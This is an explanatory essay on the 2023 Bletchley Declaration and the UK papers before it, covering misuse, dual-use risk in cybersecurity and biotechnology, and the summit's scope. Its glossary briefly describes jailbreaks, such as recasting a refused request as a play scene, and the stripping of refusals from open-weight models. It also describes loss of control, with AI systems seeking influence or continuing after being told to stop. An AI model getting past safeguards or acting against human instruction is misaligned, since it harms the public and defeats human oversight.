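# Misuse and dual-use risk in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration

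## What were the Bletchley Declaration and the UK papers written before it?

The Bletchley Declaration is a political statement on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire. In the two months before the summit, the UK government published a series of papers on what the meeting should discuss. Much of the Declaration's vocabulary appears in those papers.

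### The summit and the Declaration

Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, agreed with US President Joe Biden in June 2023 to host an international summit on the risks and regulation of AI. It lists US Vice-President Kamala Harris and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among those attending. The summit was held at Bletchley Park, the home of Britain's codebreakers during the Second World War. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the event the first of its kind and said its purpose was to find the next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

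The UK government wanted a small meeting and set a limit of around 100 participants in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). As of 31 October, its list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had 27 governments besides the UK's own, seven multilateral organisations (including the United Nations and the OECD), about 40 companies and industry bodies, and more than 40 universities, research institutes and civil society groups. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba and Tencent from China. The civil society groups had quite different concerns, and ranged from the Centre for AI Safety to the Algorithmic Justice League.

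*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of "countries represented" rather than signatures, though people commonly call the parties signatories. The parties are the European Union and 28 countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, the Republic of Korea, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

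New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024. Judith Collins, the minister responsible, announced the decision in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety* and described the Declaration as an important international agreement. The UK's list of confirmed attendees from a year earlier is poor evidence of who agreed to the Declaration, because it included New Zealand but not Chile, one of the original 28.

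The Declaration has no legal force. Axios, in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), called it non-binding, and its wording supports that description. The countries "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage", but they create no enforcement body, set no deadline for legislation and provide for no ratification. The passages on national policy leave each government free to follow its own circumstances and legal framework. The countries' agreed agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI and to develop risk-based policies at home, working together where appropriate. They also expected to meet again in 2024. The Declaration mentions cybersecurity and biotechnology in a single paragraph, as domains where the risks especially concern the governments.

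Axios also reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had signed on to the agreement, but the Declaration lists no companies. Their names are in a separate statement on safety testing from the following day, so Axios probably confused the two documents.

### The documents in date order

The Declaration is the only one of these documents whose wording all the participating governments agreed on. The earlier papers are the UK's own, and the UK issued the later testing statement as chair.

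On 4 September 2023, the UK government published a news story that set out five objectives for the summit and opened formal talks with other countries and AI companies. The participants were to do five things: reach a shared understanding of the risks, agree a process for international collaboration, identify safety measures for individual organisations, find areas for joint research (including on how to evaluate what models can do), and show how safe AI could serve the public good. The news story gave one example of the risks, the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity, and did not mention cyber attacks.

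The summit introduction followed on 25 September, and the government revised it up to 31 October. The government meant it to explain the scope of the meeting to participants and the public. It repeats the five objectives, adds a glossary, and narrows the discussion to two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. It gives biological and cyber attacks as examples of misuse. The government left bias, misinformation and job losses mainly to other international and domestic processes, saying the summit should not duplicate them.

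The longest of the papers, the discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023), was published a month later to inform the talks at Bletchley. The government's website dates it 25 October, but the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, refers to "today (Thursday 26 October)", the day of a speech by Sunak on AI, so both dates are in circulation. *Frontier AI* reviews what frontier models could do in 2023, how they might improve, and what harm might follow, under the headings of societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Eight outside experts commented on it, among them the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The government said openly that the paper concentrates on evidence for risks, and acknowledged that some experts thought some of those risks overstated.

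Two companion papers came out with it. According to the UK government's press release, Annex B, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, draws on sources including intelligence assessments. It covers how generative AI could strengthen people and groups who already pose a threat. For Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts and built five scenarios for 2030. The scenarios vary in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely it is used, and how well countries cooperate. The office offered them as plausible futures for testing policy, not as predictions. It deliberately left out largely benign scenarios because it assumed no new government intervention, and most of the experts thought intervention was necessary.

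On 27 October the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of nine practices that AI developers could adopt. Six correspond to commitments that leading companies had made in July 2023, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. The government added three: setting risk thresholds in advance and deciding what to do when a model reaches them, preventing and monitoring misuse, and checking training data for material likely to make a model more dangerous. The catalogue accompanied the safety policies that leading companies released the same day at the Technology Secretary's request, as the government announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Readers could use the catalogue to find gaps in a company's policy.

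The Declaration was published on 1 November. A smaller group met the next day, and the UK, as chair, recorded the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023), the testing statement. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies took part; China did not. In the statement, governments and developers recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, against risks to national security, safety and society. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, as its contribution to that work.

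Three of these documents carry disclaimers about government policy. The discussion paper states that it does not represent the UK government's policy position or the views of the paper's expert reviewers. Annex A is headed "Not a statement of government policy". *Emerging processes* has a narrower disclaimer, which says only that readers should not take it as "government policy that must be enacted", so the government may have favoured the practices without requiring them. The September announcement and the summit introduction have no such disclaimer and are better guides to what the government wanted from the meeting.

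Ministers gave the October papers more official weight than the disclaimers suggest. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said in the press release that the UK had become the first country "to formally summarise the risks presented by this powerful technology".

### The terms

In the UK government's discussion paper, frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed today's most advanced models. In October 2023 these were mainly large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word), such as the model behind ChatGPT. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the standard rises as models improve, and a model at the frontier in 2023 would be well behind it now.

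The documents also differ in which systems they cover. The discussion paper excludes powerful "narrow" systems, those built for a single kind of task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Declaration includes narrow AI whose capabilities could cause harm. This difference matters for biotechnology because some of the most capable biological software is narrow.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters in the name of a bank. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against human intent or that people can no longer correct. A modest example would be an automated assistant that keeps placing orders after its owner has told it to stop. According to the UK government's discussion paper, serious loss of control could occur if people hand over more and more decisions until they cannot easily take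 them back, or if systems themselves act to gain influence. The paper treats the likelihood of either as disputed.

Misuse and loss of control overlap slightly. If a person deliberately instructs a system to resist human control, the discussion paper covers that under loss of control, even though it begins with a bad actor. Deliberate disinformation counts as misuse, but a chatbot that accidentally gives wrong medical advice falls under societal harms, the UK's heading for problems such as bias, job disruption and a degraded information environment.

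Knowledge or technology is dual use when it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Software that finds weak points in a company's network is as useful to an intruder as to the company's security staff. The discussion paper applies the term to science in particular, where a model that helps to train new researchers might also help someone with malicious aims. Both uses depend on the same capability, so a policy that prevents the harmful use may also prevent some of the beneficial use.

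Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to complete a harmful task. Marginal risk is the part that remains after subtracting what existing tools already allow. For example, a chatbot that lets a swindler with poor English write a fluent letter in a minute gives him a large uplift over working unaided. But the marginal risk is small if he might have done nearly as well with a free translation website. Much of the argument over the UK's evidence depends on this comparison.

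An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, testers give a model a fixed set of exam questions and count the correct answers. A safety evaluation might count how many harmful requests the model refuses. *Emerging processes* pairs evaluation with red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for failures that a fixed set of questions would miss.

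A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, developers may train a chatbot to refuse when a user asks for a computer virus, or add a filter that blocks the answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these measures. A user whose request is refused might get the answer by rewriting the request as a scene in a play. According to the UK government's discussion paper, simple jailbreaks often worked in 2023. *Emerging processes* treated jailbreaks much as the software industry treats security flaws, and suggested that companies give outsiders a clear way to report them.

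People can also get around safeguards without jailbreaking if a model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then run or change the model. The discussion paper describes retraining such a model to remove its refusals as relatively cheap, and the developer cannot take back copies that people already have.

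## What does the Declaration say about misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology?

The Declaration addresses cybersecurity and biotechnology in half a sentence, in the middle of its fourth paragraph: "We are especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". "Such risks" refers to risks described earlier in the text, so the statement can't be understood on its own.

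The Declaration's third paragraph is about AI in general. It lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and other matters, and calls all of them critically important. The Declaration first discusses frontier AI in the fourth paragraph.

The risk paragraph on the UK government's website today matches the government's PDF of 1 November 2023 word for word. The website's update history lists one change since publication, the addition of New Zealand.

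### The risk paragraph, sentence by sentence

The Declaration says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. It defines the frontier much as the UK's earlier papers did, but also includes some narrow AI.

The second sentence gives two sources of risk, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment refers to whether a system's goals and behaviour match what people want from it. The words "intentional" and "unintended" divide the risks by whether a person means the harm. The UK government's discussion paper divides them slightly differently. It classes a bad actor telling a system to resist human control as loss of control, but under the Declaration's wording that case looks more like misuse.

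According to the third sentence, these issues exist partly because the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This explains control problems better than misuse, since a fraudster can misuse a capability that everyone understands. It does apply to misuse in one way, because a developer cannot block a harmful use if nobody knows the model is capable of it.

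The Declaration expresses special concern about "such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The phrase can only sensibly refer to the risks just named, from misuse and from issues of control, so the concern covers both. Suppose a company sets an AI agent to look for weak points in its own network, and the agent goes on to disrupt a supplier's network. Nobody meant to attack anyone, but this would be a cybersecurity risk of the sort the Declaration describes. The UK government's summit introduction was narrower. It gave biological and cyber attacks as examples of misuse alone, in which AI helps "a bad actor".

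The Declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology only as examples, with the words "domains such as". The summit introduction had also mentioned the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems. Neither phrase is in the Declaration, but a government worried about chemistry or power grids could raise either subject without going beyond the text. Still, cybersecurity and biotechnology have some political weight because they are the only two domains that 28 countries and the EU agreed to name in this way.

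The Declaration says there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from "the most significant capabilities of these AI models". It does not tie catastrophic harm to biology or cyber attacks in particular, or estimate how likely such harm is.

The paragraph ends with the governments calling it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of the actions that could address them. That sentence does not commit anyone to a particular measure against misuse in either domain.

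### Disinformation and the press release

In the sentence that names cybersecurity and biotechnology, the governments say they are also especially concerned "where frontier AI systems may amplify risks such as disinformation". To amplify a risk is to enlarge one that already exists, and propagandists spread falsehoods long before chatbots. The distinction between amplified risks and those in the two named domains is not very tidy, because criminals also broke into computers before chatbots. But the governments keep to it in the seventh paragraph, where they list what developers should prevent as "misuse and issues of control, and the amplification of other risks". The word "other" puts amplified risks in a separate group.

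Unlike the Declaration, the UK's earlier discussion paper put deliberate disinformation campaigns under misuse, alongside cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. In the Declaration's third paragraph, the governments separately note the potential for unforeseen risks from systems that can manipulate content or generate deceptive content. That passage is about AI in general and appears alongside bias and privacy.

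The UK government's press release of the same day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), removes these distinctions. It reports "particular concern caused by cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation risks". This paraphrase is fair in one respect, since "especially concerned" applies to both halves of the Declaration's sentence. But it treats disinformation as a third item of the same kind, and it drops "such as", which makes the examples look like a complete list.

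The UK's press release also departs from the agreed text by describing frontier AI as "systems where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks". The governments did not rank the risks this way in the Declaration. They called the risks at the frontier "particular" and said that the wider issues were critically important too. The Declaration itself is therefore the text to quote for what China, Brazil or the United States agreed to.

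### The words the governments used

The Declaration uses the word "misuse" twice, in the fourth paragraph and in the passage on what developers should prevent. It uses "cybersecurity" and "biotechnology" once each. It does not use the terms "dual use", "weapon", "chemical", "biological", "nuclear", "safeguard", "national security", "attack" or "terrorism". Apart from "cybersecurity", its only reference to security is to food security, which it lists among the benefits that AI might bring.

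The Declaration uses the word "actors" four times, always for those who build or oversee AI or have some other role in keeping it safe. It does not use the term "bad actor", which appears in the summit introduction. The governments therefore name misuse as a risk without describing who might commit it.

The Declaration does not use the word "weapon", but "intentional misuse" in biotechnology plainly covers an attempt to make a biological weapon, and it is unlikely that any delegation read it otherwise. *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November*, which the UK government published as chair, is more explicit about the discussions held at Bletchley that same day. Its summary of the discussion on misuse risks to "biosecurity and cybersecurity" records that the latest systems make it slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out cyber attacks or design biological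 or chemical weapons. However, the UK was speaking there for the roundtable chairs, and the participating governments had not agreed that wording line by line.

The sentence covers a very wide field because it refers to "biotechnology" rather than "biological weapons". The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 2. Use of Terms* defines biotechnology as any technology that uses living things, or material derived from them, to create or change a product or process. That definition would include brewing, plant breeding and vaccine manufacture. The Declaration neither defines the term nor adopts the treaty's definition, but the treaty shows how broad the term can be.

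The word "biotechnology" also suits a sentence about both unintended harm and misuse, because "biological weapons" would imply that someone intends to use them. "Biotechnology" could cover a laboratory accident or an engineered organism that damages crops, both of which "biological weapons" would have excluded.

The narrower term, "biological weapons", would also have pointed to existing law. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats*, the main international agreement on turning the life sciences into weapons is the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention also applies, because engineered organisms can produce chemicals, including toxins. A sentence about biological weapons would have raised questions about how AI fits under these treaties and what their members must do. The governments avoided such questions, or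 at least did not raise them, by naming a field of technology instead. This wording makes it unclear how far the sentence covers chemical weapons. A toxin made with engineered cells belongs to biotechnology on most readings, but an ordinary synthetic nerve agent does not, and would be covered only by the phrase "domains such as".

The Declaration's half-sentence names biotechnology, a mostly beneficial field, and leaves readers to decide which part of it is the problem. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* is more precise. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Its statement refers openly to "bioweapons" and describes an especially damaging case in which a sophisticated malicious actor uses AI-enabled tools to design an agent more dangerous than natural pathogens, then produces and releases it. A policymaker can work out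 from this description which steps to obstruct.

"Cybersecurity" is also open to interpretation, because it refers to a protective activity rather than to a harm such as "cyber attacks". Risks in cybersecurity could include attacks that criminals carry out with the help of AI, as well as weaknesses in AI products themselves, such as when an attacker corrupts a model's training data.

### Narrow AI and biological design tools

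The Declaration defines frontier AI mainly as general-purpose models, but it also includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". This idea predates the October negotiations over the text. It appears in an early PDF of the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which all the public events planned for October are still to come. The UK's reasons were that nobody could know for certain how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and that a general system might create risks by using narrow ones as tools.

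The Declaration gives no example of such narrow AI. The discussion paper gives AI models for bioengineering as its one example, in a diagram where the UK included "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities" in the summit's scope. The government therefore treated these tools as part of the summit's subject, but its longest paper on the risks gave them only a short passage and otherwise left narrow systems aside.

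The tools are biological design tools. By the discussion paper's definition, these systems learn from biological data and can help people to design biological agents, such as new proteins. One of them, RFdiffusion, can design biomolecules that do not exist in nature, according to *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium. These biomolecules might become new materials or medicines, or might harm plants, animals or people.

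The Declaration's definition of frontier AI is ambiguous about whether it covers such a tool. After the clause on narrow AI, the definition continues with "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If those words also apply to narrow AI, a protein design tool has to be at least as capable as the best models of the day, and it is unclear how anyone would compare it with a chatbot. However, the clause on narrow AI is set between dashes, so the words after it more naturally describe the general-purpose models. On that reading, a design tool only has to be relevant and able to cause harm.

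On this second reading, the definition of frontier AI could cover a university group's software that only designs proteins, and the Declaration's call for developers to test their systems might extend to that group. The governments set no size or capability threshold for narrow AI, and they did not explain what it should be relevant to.

The reading would also make this part of the definition more stable than the rest, because a biological design tool would stay within the definition for as long as it could cause harm, while a general-purpose model drops behind the frontier as better ones appear. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in July 2023 that "frontier model" was an "undefinable moving-target term", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

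Such breadth has drawbacks for research. EBRC argues that measures on these tools should be proportionate because the tools could benefit vaccine development, agriculture and precision medicine. That view is compatible with the Declaration, whose fifth paragraph asks countries to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance but does not apply the principle to biology.

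### The draft of 16 October

The negotiations were private, but Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported part of a draft communiqué for Bloomberg in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. Attendees had received the draft, which was dated 16 October, and officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October. The National quoted many of the same passages, but it relied on Bloomberg and so does not independently confirm them.

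The draft already contained the concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Milligan and Deutsch paraphrase that passage, so it is unclear from their report whether the draft used "such as" or whether disinformation came next. They quote other passages, which can be compared directly with the Declaration.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | "that could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
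| Misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| What a control problem is | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Degree of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
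| What developers build | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The clearest change is that "dangerous", which appears four times in the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote, never appears in the final text. One replacement, "potentially harmful", means nearly the same as "potentially dangerous", but another, "most significant capabilities", changes the meaning. People would rather a model did not have dangerous capabilities, but a significant capability may be what makes a model useful. The final wording therefore comes closer to the idea of dual use, although the governments never use the term.

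The draft also described misuse and issues of control as "the most significant" risks at the frontier. The final text states that "substantial" risks "may" arise from them.

The final text of the Declaration omits the reported draft phrase about AI systems that seek influence. It describes a gap between what people intend and what a system does, which covers the draft's case of a machine that acts against people as well as many more ordinary ones. The UK's discussion paper, published nine days after the date of the draft, uses almost the same words as the omitted phrase, but attributes the worry to "some experts" and adds that others contest it.

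The final text is weaker than the draft in some places but not in others. It kept the word "catastrophic", and "serious" harm is arguably worse than the draft's "significant" harm. It also says that the capabilities are hard to predict, which the sentence Bloomberg quoted from the draft does not. Some of the edits may have been stylistic. For example, once the capabilities had become "significant", keeping "significant" harm would have repeated the word in the same sentence. Other edits did soften the language: AI "must" be safe and trustworthy in the draft but "should" be in the Declaration, and "clear" metrics for evaluating models became "appropriate" ones.

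None of this shows who asked for a change. The draft is known only from press reports, which quote selected passages, and there may have been other versions between 16 October and 1 November. The UK's press release on the first day of the summit still used the draft's phrase "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities", perhaps because it was based on an earlier version of the text.

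## Why did the UK limit the summit to misuse and loss of control?

The UK government chose the summit's scope before the earliest known draft of the Declaration. It published its introduction to the summit on 25 September 2023, three weeks before the date on the draft that Bloomberg saw. Formal talks with other countries had begun in early September, so some of them may have influenced the scope, but the reasons in the introduction are the UK's own.

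### How the UK sorted the risks

The UK government defined AI safety very broadly, as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, at any scale from one person to the whole world. The definition included psychological and economic harm as well as physical, so it would cover bias and job losses. The government then limited the summit to a few harms it thought most likely to appear at the frontier of AI, and sorted these into misuse and loss of control.

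The introduction describes misuse fairly concretely. A bad actor might use new AI capabilities to help with a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems, which might kill people. Loss of control is covered in a single sentence about advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions", with no examples, so a delegate who read the introduction in September would have had a much clearer picture of misuse than of loss of control.

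The government also wanted countries to work together to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors". A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a terrorist cell or a criminal gang, so the phrase does not cover misuse by governments.

The UK set aside misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the mass automation of tasks that software can do faster and more cheaply than people. It said it did not mean to minimise these risks, and it accepted that frontier models could cause them too. But it considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. Internationally, it named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. At home, it pointed to its own white paper on AI regulation. It also arranged four pre-summit events with outside bodies, including one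 with the British Academy on AI for the public good, and promised to use the results in the planning.

The summit's scope did not change during October. The UK government's early PDF of the introduction and the 31 October version contain the same passage on misuse and loss of control.

### Were other forums dealing with the rest?

The government named the four forums without describing their work. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019 that cover fairness, transparency and accountability. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts founded in 2020, ran research projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it adopted in May 2024. The G7 countries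 had started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 to agree guidance on generative AI.

The UK's reason is therefore strongest for bias and discrimination, which the OECD's principles and the draft treaty already addressed. It is weaker for mass automation, where the Global Partnership was mainly studying the problem. None of the four had binding rules on AI in force in September 2023.

In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Michael Frank justifies a separate meeting differently, writing that the existing forums either concentrate on other aspects of AI governance or consist of advanced economies. He counts nine countries at the summit that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Ukraine is in the Council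 of Europe, but the other eight had no seat in any of the forums on the UK's list.

This is a good reason to hold a new summit, but not to keep misinformation off its agenda. If the UK wanted a conversation that included Kenya and Nigeria, it made little sense to leave a subject that affects their elections to forums they did not belong to.

The argument about duplication also applies to the subjects the UK kept. The Biological Weapons Convention already banned biological weapons. Frank writes that every country at Bletchley was a party to it, which is right except for Israel. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers, published two days before the summit, also covers biological and cyber risks. Overlap with other work cannot have been the only test, or the UK would have had to drop some of its own agenda.

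The UK also argued that misuse and loss of control were the harms most likely to appear at the frontier. A month later, its own experts only partly supported this. They judged in the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* that digital risks, such as cyber attacks and fraud, were the most likely and would have the highest impact up to 2025. But they expected risks to political systems and societies, including the manipulation of populations, to become just as significant over the same period. Annex B covers generative AI in general, so it does not directly contradict a claim about the frontier, but it makes it hard to conclude that misinformation was the less pressing problem.

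### Where the pairing of biology and cyber came from

By early June 2023, Matt Clifford, a technology investor advising Sunak, was warning that AI could aid both biological and cyber attacks. He was helping the prime minister set up a government taskforce on AI models, as The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported on 5 June. According to The Independent, he told TalkTV that people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or launch "large-scale cyber attacks". The interview became known for headlines that AI could kill many humans within two years, but Clifford later said they did not reflect his views, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

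The same pairing appeared in American policy the following month, when leading AI companies agreed on 21 July to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have testers attack their models and look for dangers, including in "bio, cyber, and other safety areas". The detailed list begins with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, followed by cyber capabilities, and then covers systems that control physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". The accompanying fact sheet, which WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes, describes "the most significant sources of AI risks, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity". The Declaration's phrase "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" closely resembles this wording.

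Four days later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, addressed a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he divided AI's risks by when he expected them. The short-term risks included privacy, copyright, bias and misinformation. For the medium term, two to three years away, he feared large-scale misuse in "cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry, and especially biology". For the long term, he worried that people might lose control of more autonomous systems.

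Amodei based the warning about biology on a six-month study Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. They asked whether models could supply the specialised knowledge that an attacker would not find on Google or in a textbook. He reported that models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He projected a larger danger within two or three years, when models might fill in all the missing steps if progress continued at the same pace and developers did not prevent it. He gave senators only a coarse summary and offered the details in private briefings, so outsiders could not check the finding from his testimony.

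He wanted tests for national security risks to have "top priority" because those risks were both near and severe, which is close to the UK's position in September. His medium-term and long-term risks correspond to the UK's two categories, and his short-term list included most of the risks the UK set aside. He also said that Congress was already considering proposals on the short-term risks, much as the UK would say that other forums were dealing with them. But he thought the tests could also cover bias and misinformation.

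*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) gave the word "frontier" much of its policy meaning. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as researchers at universities and think tanks, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its four examples of such capabilities are helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation, carrying out unprecedented cyber attacks, and evading human control. The UK's two categories cover all of these except disinformation, and the UK left misinformation to other forums.

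### Influence and resemblance

These documents closely resemble the UK's scope, but only some of the influence is on record. According to the White House fact sheet, listed in AGORA's database of AI policies as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), American officials had consulted the UK and other governments on the commitments and hoped they would complement the UK's summit. British officials therefore knew about the American list well before they published their own scope, and they later drew on it for *Emerging processes*. However, Sunak's advisers cannot have first met the pairing in the commitments, because Clifford had used it on television in June.

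The evidence for *Frontier AI Regulation* as a source is weaker. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of "severe risks to public safety and global security". In a statement to the UK Parliament on 19 September, the government described systems that "could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". The government may well have borrowed the wording, though both expressions are common in policy writing. In the summit introduction, it acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors", but did not name them.

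The UK's definition also differed from the paper's. Anderljung and colleagues included dangerous capabilities in their definition of a frontier model and excluded narrow systems, which they thought more targeted rules should cover. The UK's definition does not require dangerous capabilities, and its summit covered some narrow systems.

The only evidence linking Amodei's testimony to the UK's choice is that the two are similar. He mentioned briefing US government officials and researchers at private institutes, but no British officials. Between April and September, the UK's Government Office for Science also consulted experts for its own paper on future risks (GO-Science, 2023), so British officials were studying the subject before any of the July documents appeared.

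None of the American sources explains why the UK left out so much. The White House kept bias and discrimination among the risks to test for, Amodei thought tests could cover them, and Anderljung and colleagues counted disinformation among the dangers of frontier models. Biological and cyber risks were shared concerns by the summer of 2023, but the UK appears to have made its own decision to send the other subjects elsewhere.

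### The Taskforce and the people who prepared the summit

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, gives the best explanation of the UK's priorities. The government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and had Hogarth report directly to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, according to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce's job was to research AI safety and to seize the technology's opportunities.

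The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned of both cyber and biological risks in the opening paragraph of its first progress report, published on 7 September. A system that approaches human ability at writing software "could increase cybersecurity threats", and one that gets better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". Of the two, the UK government's announcement on 4 September had mentioned only biosecurity, but the introduction of 25 September mentions both.

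Three of the seven founding members of the Taskforce's advisory board came from national security: the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a deputy national security adviser, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio, who had appeared beside Amodei at the Senate hearing, also joined. The early partners included RAND, an American research institute, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. The Taskforce also took on two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. One of them, Divya Siddarth, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. By 30 October, when Hogarth (2023) published a second progress report, the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations "across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour".

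Hogarth explained the choice to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Harding asked whether the Taskforce cared only about risks, not opportunities. He replied that it was "a sequencing challenge". People "inside the frontier community" had started to point to problems in cybersecurity and biosecurity, he said, and the government wanted to get ahead of them because they could cause large-scale harm. It had put national security risks first and would build up its work on other areas in parallel.

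This is the clearest evidence of where the emphasis came from, because the Taskforce's chair credited people who worked on the most advanced models. He did not name them, and he was explaining the Taskforce's priorities rather than the summit's scope. But he told the committee that the Taskforce was trying to be ready for the summit on "core questions around safety as it applies to national security", so the two were closely connected.

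Hogarth's evidence also suggests a practical reason. The British state already employed people who had spent their careers defending the country against cyber and biological attacks, so a new team that started with these two fields could draw on them. Hogarth wanted to combine their knowledge with that of AI researchers. He added that "you tend to do nothing" if you try to do everything at once.

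The Communications and Digital Committee also heard a different ranking of risks from Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. She said the near-term risks that concerned her most were mass disinformation, effects on the labour market and large-scale cyber attacks. The summit introduction, published 13 days later, left two of the three to other forums. Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth answered that the Taskforce was 11 weeks old and would appoint more members.

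Clifford and Jonathan Black prepared the summit as the Prime Minister's Representatives. Reuters' *Britain sets priorities for November global AI safety summit* (2023) describes Black as a former senior diplomat and Clifford as a tech expert. In September they opened talks with other countries and AI companies. Clifford was also vice chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board, and the Taskforce cited his two positions as a sign of how closely the government was coordinating its work on frontier AI. He is the most visible link between the June pairing and the September scope, but the government did not publish who drafted the introduction. The government's papers give little information about Black beyond his title and his part in the talks.

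### The exclusion of military uses

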